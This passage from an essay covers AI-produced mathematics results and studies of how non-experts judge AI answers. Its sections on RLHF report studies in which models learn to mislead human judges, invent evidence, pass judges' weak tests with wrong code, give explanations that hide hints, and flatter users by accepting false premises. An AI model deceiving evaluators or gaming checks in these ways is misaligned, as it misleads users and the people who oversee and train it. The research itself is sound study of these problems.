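Both theorems were new, but the claim that a decade had passed without progress was false, because the earlier papers had made progress in that time. Those papers don't make Astra's results worthless. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument about groups "creative and at the same time elementary". Human mathematicians also combine existing ideas, and they get credit for the combination if they say where the ideas came from.

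### An amateur and Erdős problem 1196

In April 2026, Liam Price entered another problem from Bloom's list into ChatGPT. Price was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics and did not know the problem's history. He told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*) that GPT-5.4 Pro answered his single prompt with what looked to him like a correct solution. Erdős problems vary so much in difficulty and significance that solving one proves little by itself, but people who knew the subject well had tried and failed to solve this one.

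The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another exactly. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} is not, because 4 and 6 both divide 12. The prime numbers form an infinite primitive set. Erdős gave each primitive set A a score by adding up one term for every number a in it:

f(A) = sum of 1 / (a log a),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score of {4, 6, 9} is about 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.32. Large numbers add less to the score, but a set can contain infinitely many of them. Jared Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved in his doctoral thesis in 2022 that no primitive set has a higher score than the primes, which score about 1.64.

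Problem 1196 is to find how high the score can be if every number in the set is large. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that the maximum falls towards 1 as the smallest allowed number increases. Lichtman had proved an upper bound of about 1.399 but had been unable to reduce it to 1.

The new idea came from the output of GPT-5.4 Pro, and Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, develop it in full. Start with a whole number and keep dividing it by randomly chosen factors until only 1 is left. Each factor q must be a prime or a power of a prime. If the current number is n, the probability of dividing by q is

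Λ(q) / log n,

where Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of the prime p. These probabilities always add up to 1. From 12, the next number is 4 with a probability of 44%, 6 with a probability of 28%, and 3 with a probability of 28%.

Every number on such a path divides all the numbers before it, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The members' chances of being on the path therefore add up to at most 1. The rest of the proof shows that, with a suitable random starting point, the chance of passing through a large number a is at least 1/(a log a), apart from an error that shrinks as the numbers grow. The set's score is the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members, so it can't be much more than 1.

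Mathematicians in related areas knew the formula behind these probabilities well, but none had applied it to this kind of question. Price, who did not know that, sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge who had worked with him on other Erdős problems. Barreto realised that it was unusual and alerted experts. Lichtman found that ChatGPT's proof was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao produced a shorter version that made the main idea clearer. Barreto also used software from Math Inc. to have a computer check the proof (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao wrote the resulting paper with four others.

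The failed attempts show that people found the problem difficult, but Tao said that everyone who tried it had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that it may have been easier than they expected. He explained, according to heise's *Creative solution*, that they had begun by translating the problem from whole numbers into a continuous setting, while the model kept to whole numbers. If twenty people fail after taking the same first step, their failures are not much better evidence of difficulty than one failure.

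Tao told Scientific American that the result was "a nice achievement" and offered a new way to think about large numbers, but that its long-term significance was not yet clear. A paper by Alexeev and colleagues the following month provided some evidence of its significance. They used the same method to prove a second conjecture from 1966, give a shorter proof of the theorem in Lichtman's thesis, and settle a corrected version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long seen as a unifying result for the area. Someone else, also using GPT-5.4, answered another of Erdős's questions with similar methods. But all of these results are close to the original problem, and the method has not yet worked on a related question about sets that include fractions. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who is critical of the hype about AI, called the solution to problem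 1196 "reasonably interesting", a description he would not give earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

An expert who had ignored the proof because Price had never been to university would have missed a real discovery. Price chose to try the problem, saw that the answer might be right and sent it to someone who knew more than he did. But he could not have judged from the output whether the proof was new, difficult or important, and he had only a limited way to tell whether it was correct. Castelvecchi reports that Price and Barreto routinely give ChatGPT's proofs back to it and ask it to find errors until it reports no more. Models miss many errors in such checks and report some that don't exist. Without Barreto and Lichtman, the proof might have gone unread. According to heise, Tao warned that people had run models on Erdős problems thousands of times and reported only the full or partial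 successes, so this case doesn't show how often a single prompt will solve one.

### Steps that look obvious afterwards

Experts sometimes play down a result because its main step was obvious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to this complaint in September 2025, after people argued online about how trivial a suggestion from GPT-5 was. *The QMA Singularity* (Aaronson, 2025) describes a proof about the limits of quantum computing that he wrote with Freek Witteveen. They had a table of numbers that varied with a parameter, and needed to show that its largest eigenvalue, a quantity calculated from the whole table, could not stay extremely close to 1 for long.

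GPT-5's first answer was confident, plausible and wrong. Aaronson told it why, and after a few more attempts it suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) for every eigenvalue λ. This sum is very large if any eigenvalue is close to 1; an eigenvalue of 0.999, for example, contributes 1,000. It is also a rational function (one polynomial divided by another) of limited complexity, which restricts how it can behave as the parameter changes. The suggestion worked, and the exchange took about half an hour. Aaronson thought that he and Witteveen would have needed a week or two to solve the problem themselves.

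One reader commented that the formula seemed really obvious. Aaronson agreed that it "should have" been obvious, and said it would have been if he and Witteveen had known more or asked other experts. But researchers often get stuck on this kind of step, so he thought a tool that can supply it was extremely valuable.

This is a good reply to an expert whose only objection is that a step looks easy, because people who know an answer find it hard to imagine not seeing it. Problem 1196 supports Aaronson, because the formula was familiar and Lichtman had worked on primitive sets for years without using it in this way. It is better to ask whether anyone who needed the step had already taken it than whether it looks obvious now.

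The reply is weaker against more specific objections. Several readers told Aaronson that his formula was a standard tool in the study of random matrices, known there as the Stieltjes transform. Anyone can check this objection about novelty in the literature. Aaronson had already said that GPT-5 might have seen something similar in its training data. Another reader, Phillip Harris, proposed a different function, which Aaronson thought would simplify the proof and solve one of the paper's open problems. GPT-5's suggestion had still been useful, but it was neither entirely new nor the best available.

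Aaronson's argument also can't show that a step is valuable, because many worthless steps are obvious too. His evidence for the suggestion's value was that it completed a proof two experts wanted, and that they could check it themselves. A non-specialist who uses the argument to defend a result needs the same kind of evidence. Without Aaronson's expertise, that person might have accepted GPT-5's first answer, which was wrong.

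### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. If a proof passes, the stated theorem follows from the definitions and the basic rules of mathematics. A non-specialist can therefore use Lean to judge whether a model's proof is correct without understanding the argument.

In May 2026, Castelvecchi reported that people could write only a limited range of mathematics in Lean. By 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had used an internal AI model to produce an enormous Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed.

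Someone still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out. Suppose someone translating problem 1196 into Lean defines a primitive set as one in which no number divides any number in the set, instead of "any other number". Every number divides itself, so only the empty set fits this definition, and its score is 0. Lean would then accept an easy proof that the score never exceeds 1, but that proof would not answer Erdős's question. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so checking them is quicker than reading the whole argument, but it requires knowing both Lean and the subject.

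Passing the check also doesn't show that a result is new. Boris Alexeev, one of Price's co-authors, used an OpenAI tool to write Lean proofs of the theorem about the primes in Lichtman's thesis. The proofs passed, although the theorem was already four years old. The solutions that GPT-5 found in October 2025 could pass too, if someone translated them correctly into Lean. Lean doesn't measure importance either, since it can check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as well as it could a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

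Mathematicians can now be certain that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three new results in order of how well mathematicians had "digested" them. The first had a proof that people could read. The last, Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, existed only in Lean, and mathematicians had just begun to work out its strategy.

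Tao (2026) thinks that most of the value of solving a mathematical problem comes from the understanding gained. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, he calls solving famous problems "only a proxy goal" for developing mathematical insight. Without that insight, he writes, even the Navier–Stokes problem matters much less than popular accounts suggest.

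This view fits some problems better than others. Many theorems assume the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, so a correct proof of it would be important even if no one could follow it, because it would remove the assumption from all of them. Fewer results depend on the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, so more of the value of a solution probably lies in the ideas that mathematicians can take from it.

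### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so under these equations. The alternative, called a blowup, is that its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

Engineers and forecasters use the equations to design aircraft and predict the weather, but according to Quanta Magazine, a blowup has no practical consequences for now. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, while real fluids are made of molecules. The result is important because it is surprising that such simple physical laws can lead to a blowup even in theory.

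On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that blowups can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that around 10,000 copies of the model, working together, found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. The proof is correct, but specialists disagreed about how much it had settled.

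Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the problem, which contains four statements labelled A to D. Proving any one of them is enough to solve the problem. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always moves smoothly. Under C and D, a blowup can occur, and a smooth outside force, which mathematicians call forcing, is allowed. Gravity and the push of a propeller are everyday examples. OpenAI's model proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit while its energy remains finite.

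Most experts leave the force out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blowup occurs. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, some of them might therefore say that OpenAI had solved the problem only through a loophole, or not at all. One could suspect that the force caused the blowup and the fluid merely responded. OpenAI answers that the force stays smooth even as the speed grows without limit, so the breakdown comes from the fluid's own motion. Fefferman said he was thrilled that the problem was solved. Checking the proof in Lean can't resolve this disagreement, because nobody involved doubts the theorem.

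The approach came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In the simplified version that Tao gives, the equations have the form

N(u) = f,

where u is the motion of the fluid and f is the force required to produce it. Start with a smooth motion u₀, then add a correction u₁ that varies over much shorter distances, chosen so that

N(u₀ + u₁) ≈ N(u₀).

The correction makes the motion more extreme but requires hardly any extra force. Repeating this with finer and finer corrections can produce a blowup. The hard part is to keep the total force smooth. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a blowup this way for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but their force was too rough to meet the prize problem's standard. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used several AI models to make the force smooth.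 They announced their result the night before OpenAI's announcement.

| Announced in 2026 | Equations | Outside force | Who proved the blowup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI |
| 8 September | Euler | None | OpenAI's agents |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI's agents |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI |

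The last result, in November, answered the question that most experts had in mind, ten weeks after OpenAI had answered the official one. The experts had been right that a blowup can occur with or without the force, but the November proof required more than removing the force from the September one. Tao explains that Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at different scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it.

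There was also a dispute about credit, which affects how much of the novelty belongs to OpenAI's model. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had turned to forcing after hearing about his work with Alpöge. He also asked whether the pair's private prompts to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, could have helped the company. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort, and that it later connected the rumour to Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says that it assigned all four of Fefferman's statements to different groups of agents, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It recognises their priority for the Euler equations with a force. It says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

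Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches appeared different, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. A proof doesn't record where its ideas came from, so specialists have to compare the arguments and the dates.

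Early coverage made the model look more independent than it was. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had finished the proof with a single prompt. According to OpenAI, staff set agents to work on all of the Clay Institute's open prize problems and some easier ones, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas from one group to another. The model still found the proof, but with a great deal of elicitation and several million dollars of computing.

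According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

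## What lay judges get right and wrong

Liam Price thought that ChatGPT's answer to Erdős problem 1196 looked right, and he knew someone who could check it. Most people who ask a language model about an unfamiliar subject can rely only on their own impression. Researchers have tested such impressions by showing the same output to experts and lay people. Lay people often prefer the same answer as experts when the other is much worse, but they are poor at noticing errors in an answer that reads well.

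### Machine translation

Translation researchers met this problem before chatbots became popular. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Microsoft announced that its system had matched the quality of human translators. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores that judges gave to human and machine translations. The judges were bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Parity is easier to reach with less observant judges, because they miss subtle errors and so give both translations similar scores.

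Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers who had no translation qualifications. The judges ranked three translations of each sentence, one by a human, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google Translate, and could see the neighbouring sentences. On news originally written in Chinese, both groups put the human translation first and Google's last. The professionals placed the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's on the study's scale, while the non-experts placed it 0.38 points ahead, which was not a significant difference.

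The two professionals also agreed with each other more often than the non-experts did, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Both scores here are low, and two professionals are a small sample. The choice of text also affected the results. Half of Microsoft's Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and on sentences like these its system scored slightly higher than the human translator.

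*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test at Google, in which 276 crowd workers and six professionals scored ten English-to-German translations, three by people and seven by machines, on the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd's average scores ran from 4.85 to 5.31, and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16. Both groups gave the top two places to human translations and the last place to the same machine. But the professionals ranked the third human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, above every machine, while the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate.

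Professionals also marked individual errors by type and severity. For Chinese to English, the ranking based on these marks correlated negatively with the official ranking from a 2020 competition, which used 115 crowd workers. The human translation in the official ranking came last of nine, but the professionals' marks put it ahead of every machine. Lack of expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, because the crowd workers compared each translation with another English version, not with the Chinese.

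### Writing

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and writers from top American writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 readers from such programmes and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the AI's writing about 27% of the time (an odds ratio of 0.13), while the general readers preferred it about 57% of the time.

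The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors. Now both groups preferred the AI passages, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. A related analysis, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), found that the gap between experts and lay readers on writing quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The gap shrank partly because the trained readers had marked down the clichés in the prompted passages, and fine-tuning removed most of them.

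The general readers' first verdict should not be treated as an error, because good prose has no answer key to check it against, unlike the facts in a translation. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) argues that what counts as good writing depends on the reader, and describes a mostly lay group that values readability and a rich vocabulary. The general readers also disagreed with each other about the quality of the prompted passages (kappa = 0.08), so the average of 57% is a poor guide to what any one of them would enjoy. Someone who posts that a chatbot writes better than professionals should say which readers think so.

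### Medical advice and emotional support

A pleasant but wrong answer about medicine can do real harm. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers for accuracy. Lay participants, who did not know who had written what, then judged a selection:

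| Answer | Judged valid | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, accurate according to physicians | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, doubtful or inaccurate according to physicians | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |

The lay participants rated the accurate AI answers higher than the others, but they accepted nearly nine in ten of the AI answers that physicians had doubted. The comparison with the doctors is harder to interpret because the doctors' answers were often hasty and garbled. Six other physicians who judged the answers blind found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. Physicians who could see the source rated the AI's answers much lower, so experts also need to judge answers blind. GPT-3 is very old, and current models make fewer medical errors, but that doesn't make the remaining errors easier for a patient to spot.

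*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in lay judgements of a recent model. The study collected nearly 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Luna to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. Among other things, it measured whether a reply endorsed the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame. For example, if someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday out of spite, a reply can comfort them without agreeing about the spite. Telling the model to answer as a close friend produced more endorsement, and telling it to answer as a therapist produced less. Lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified.

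A non-specialist can sometimes pick the better of two answers as well as an expert does, but still not know whether it is safe to follow. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment with physicians' answers. They preferred the physicians' answers in 99%, 97% and 100% of cases respectively. They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors. The beginner found errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

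Experts also disagree with one another on some tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how experts, attentive non-experts and language models classify texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models classified alike, but 60% of the time on texts that the models classified differently. Agreement among non-experts was similarly high for the first group of texts and also fell for the second. When a lay person and a single expert disagree about a text in the second group, another expert might well side with the lay person.

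### Why wrong answers look right

Readers who can't check whether an answer is correct have to judge it by qualities such as its grammar, structure and confidence. In people, these qualities often go with knowledge, because someone who understands a subject can usually explain it clearly. But a language model also writes fluently about subjects it gets wrong, so a clear explanation is a much less reliable sign that its answer is correct.

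Readers can rely on different visible signs. Participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on lawyers' advice, although the model's advice was more complex. One explanation the paper offers is that readers took complexity for quality. Lawyers did not rate the advice, however, so the participants may have been right to prefer the model's.

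Lay judges also can't spot some errors without background knowledge or a check against the source. A patient who doesn't know that two drugs interact won't notice that a warning is missing. Gemini's invented deletion in the Carroll letter looked like careful scholarship to anyone who had not compared it with the handwriting.

An explanation can also give false reassurance. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 medical exam questions with a hint that named a wrong option. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. When explaining these answers, ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A user who includes a guess in the prompt may receive a medical argument for it and mistake the argument for independent support.

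### Training on human approval

Developers often use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict the ratings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of wrong answers that sound convincing, this process rewards the language model for producing them.

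*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. The judges earned more when they were correct.

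Training raised the share of answers that judges approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Judges became much more likely to approve wrong answers:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
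| Programs | Two simple tests, imitating human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the model's training than before. But the model's arguments had become more consistent, and its invented evidence more believable. In one case the model made up economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote while failing many of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

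Wen and colleagues used small, now outdated models, gave judges little time, and did not compare judges with different levels of expertise. Their results on programs are still a warning to people who know some code, because the judges knew how to program and could run tests, but still approved nearly half of the wrong programs. Writing a few simple tests is a weak check on a model that was rewarded in training for passing simple tests.

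*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other forms of misleading language became more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a similar process can produce flattery. If raters tend to reward answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and a language model trained against it then accepts false premises more often.

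However, training a model to be more persuasive doesn't always make its falsehoods subtler. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model's fabricated claims became easier to identify as training went on. Models identified the claims in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether a lay person would have noticed them too.

### From one success to the next task

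Someone who has judged an answer correctly still has to decide what else the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe how people do this with a "human generalization function", which gives a person's confidence that a model will answer question x correctly once they have seen its answer to another question, x′.

One study collected 18,972 examples from online participants, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimates. A small language model could partly predict their revisions. Participants were more likely to revise an estimate after seeing a wrong answer (a predicted probability of 46%) than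 after seeing a right one (32%).

These expectations are often more accurate for people than for models. Participants who saw that a model had calculated an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. This would be a reasonable inference about a person, but Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out where one player ended up in a football puzzle but failed on an almost identical question about another player.

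A more capable model can give its user wrong answers more often. Suppose model A answers only arithmetic questions correctly, while model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. After a few trials, a user gives A only arithmetic, and it gets all 100 questions right. The user also sees B succeed at advanced calculus, so gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, elementary calculus and advanced calculus. B gets 200 right and 100 wrong, so its accuracy in use is 67%, although it can do everything A can. Whether the user is worse off with B depends on how much harm the 100 errors do.

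Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's predicted expectations, with a weight α on the questions that the model got wrong:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's confidence in it. A larger α suits a more cautious user, who relies on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). GPT-4 had the best average score of the eight models for a user who needs 50% confidence, but the worst for one who needs 99%, which the researchers attribute to people's overconfidence in the larger models. But all eight scores at the 99% level fell between 0.379 and 0.392, so this is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. The study provides stronger evidence that people who see a model succeed at one task expect it to succeed at others where it fails.

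### Whether larger numbers help

If one lay judge is unreliable, it seems natural to ask a hundred. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. Suppose that n people, where n is odd, vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

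where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If p is 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%.

The argument has two premises. Each voter must be right more than half the time, because adding voters who are usually wrong makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only 2% of the time. The voters' errors must also be independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make the next person's more likely. If everyone falls for the same invented statistic, adding voters mostly repeats the mistake.

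High average accuracy isn't enough to satisfy these premises. If lay judges are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 15% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is more convincing, their average accuracy is 71%. A very large crowd deciding by majority vote gets almost all of the ordinary questions right and almost all of the deceptive ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80% however many people join. If enough people find a wrong answer convincing, the crowd will also be nearly unanimous in choosing it.

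Figures from Wen and colleagues show how training a model on people's ratings could stop a crowd of lay judges from catching its wrong answers. A judge approved 41.0% of the model's wrong answers to reading questions before this training and 65.1% after it. If every wrong answer had the same chance of fooling each judge independently, a majority of 101 judges would have rejected about 97% of wrong answers before training and about 0.1% after. Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so the actual change would be less extreme.

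Pooling many people's judgments removes random errors, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. It did not remove the preference for literal translations that the 276 crowd workers shared. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two-fifths of the endorsements went undetected even after pooling. A hundred likes on a post about a deciphered script are even weaker evidence than a hundred votes, because people can see that others have already liked it.

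### Public voting on Arena

The best-known public vote on AI models is Arena, formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

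where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings, and finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes that don't end in a tie, while a lead of 20 points means winning about 53%. With enough votes the site can estimate even a small lead precisely, but precision doesn't show whether the voters preferred the correct answer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published by Singh and colleagues in April 2025, criticised the ranking. It found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which can help a developer train a model to suit voters' tastes. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells competing models.

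The private tests create the same problem as posting only the best of many runs. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated version will appear about 20 points better than it is. LMArena replied that developers could submit as many versions as they wanted, and that this was not unfair to those who submitted fewer. If the versions differ in quality, picking the one that people prefer is a sensible way to develop a product. Votes cast after the release will gradually correct a lucky rating, as long as the company releases the version it tested.

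Meta advertised second place on a leaderboard based on users' votes for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Small random errors can't explain that gap, so Meta had evidently found a style that voters liked.

Arena has tried to reduce the influence of style by adjusting its ratings for the length and formatting of answers. A program can count words and bullet points, but adjusting for convincing falsehoods would require first finding out which answers are false. Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are untrained and anonymous and often spend about a minute on an answer. The votes are good evidence of which answers visitors to the site prefer, but only indirect evidence of which model answers legal or medical questions more accurately.

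### Clarity, tone and fit

Users are the best judges of some things, such as whether an explanation made sense to them. An expert who already understands the subject may be a worse judge of that. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. They scored the AI's answers above the physicians' for clarity (4.8 to 4.6) and empathy (4.1 to 3.2), both of which patients can judge for themselves. They also rated the AI's answers as more complete (4.5 to 3.4), but a surgeon would have to confirm that nothing important was missing.

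Vibe-testing is most useful for questions of this kind. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 82% of the 51 respondents said they had vibe-tested models, most often by trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with how they worked. Most were technical people who could often check correctness by running the code, which a hobbyist with a court roll can't do.

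Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube. They found that people personalise both the task they set and the standard by which they judge the answer. In one example, a reviewer asked two models to explain something to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking, then praised an answer as intuitive and familiar. Another person who wanted a shorter answer could use the same prompt and just as reasonably prefer the other model.

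The experiment with personalised coding problems used four invented programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer. Personalising the problems changed the results most for the beginner. From the beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, in only 3% of comparisons on the original problems but in 77% on the personalised ones. For the advanced developer, its win rate fell from 91% to 58%.

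This seems to be because GPT-5.1 gave concise solutions by default, while the smaller model explained its code at length, like a tutor. GPT-5.1 also explained more once the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking. A beginner who tried only the original problems might have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.1 was bad at teaching, because those prompts didn't ask it to teach.

Six graduate students checked a small sample of the AI judges' verdicts. They agreed with the judges in 89% of comparisons on the original problems, but their check of the personalised ones was inconclusive. Part of the change may therefore reflect the AI judges' preferences.

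The experiment kept correctness separate from preference. A program first ran the code from both models, and if only one solution worked, that model won. The judges' views on clarity and style counted only when both solutions worked or both failed. Someone who asks two chatbots for a spreadsheet formula can follow the same order by testing both formulas on a column whose total they already know, then choosing the explanation they prefer.

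## Whose word a non-specialist can take

Users can test a spreadsheet formula on a column whose total they already know, but few people can test a reading of medieval handwriting or a translation of Linear A. Everyone else has to take someone's word for it, and those who offer an opinion often disagree. Sometimes the only assessment available comes from the model that produced the answer.

### The novice and the two experts

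In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a person should choose between two experts who contradict each other. He assumes that this person, whom he calls a novice, either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them. If one linguist says that Tom Di Mino has deciphered Linear A and another says he hasn't, a novice who knows no Semitic languages can't settle the matter by reading the 408 translations. But the novice may still have good reasons to trust one linguist more than the other. Goldman names five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

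Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric statements, which only specialists can judge, and exoteric ones, which a novice can judge too. Only a specialist can judge whether the root N-W-Y suits a Cretan prayer, but anyone with a sign list can check whether the inscription also contains the ordinary sign for NA. Even when most of an argument is esoteric, a novice can see whether each expert answers the other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since a practised debater can produce those without knowing much. Chatbots weaken both signs because they supply a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, so someone defending a bad decipherment never has to leave an objection unanswered or take long to reply.

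Agreement among experts seems more solid, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' acceptance of it. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

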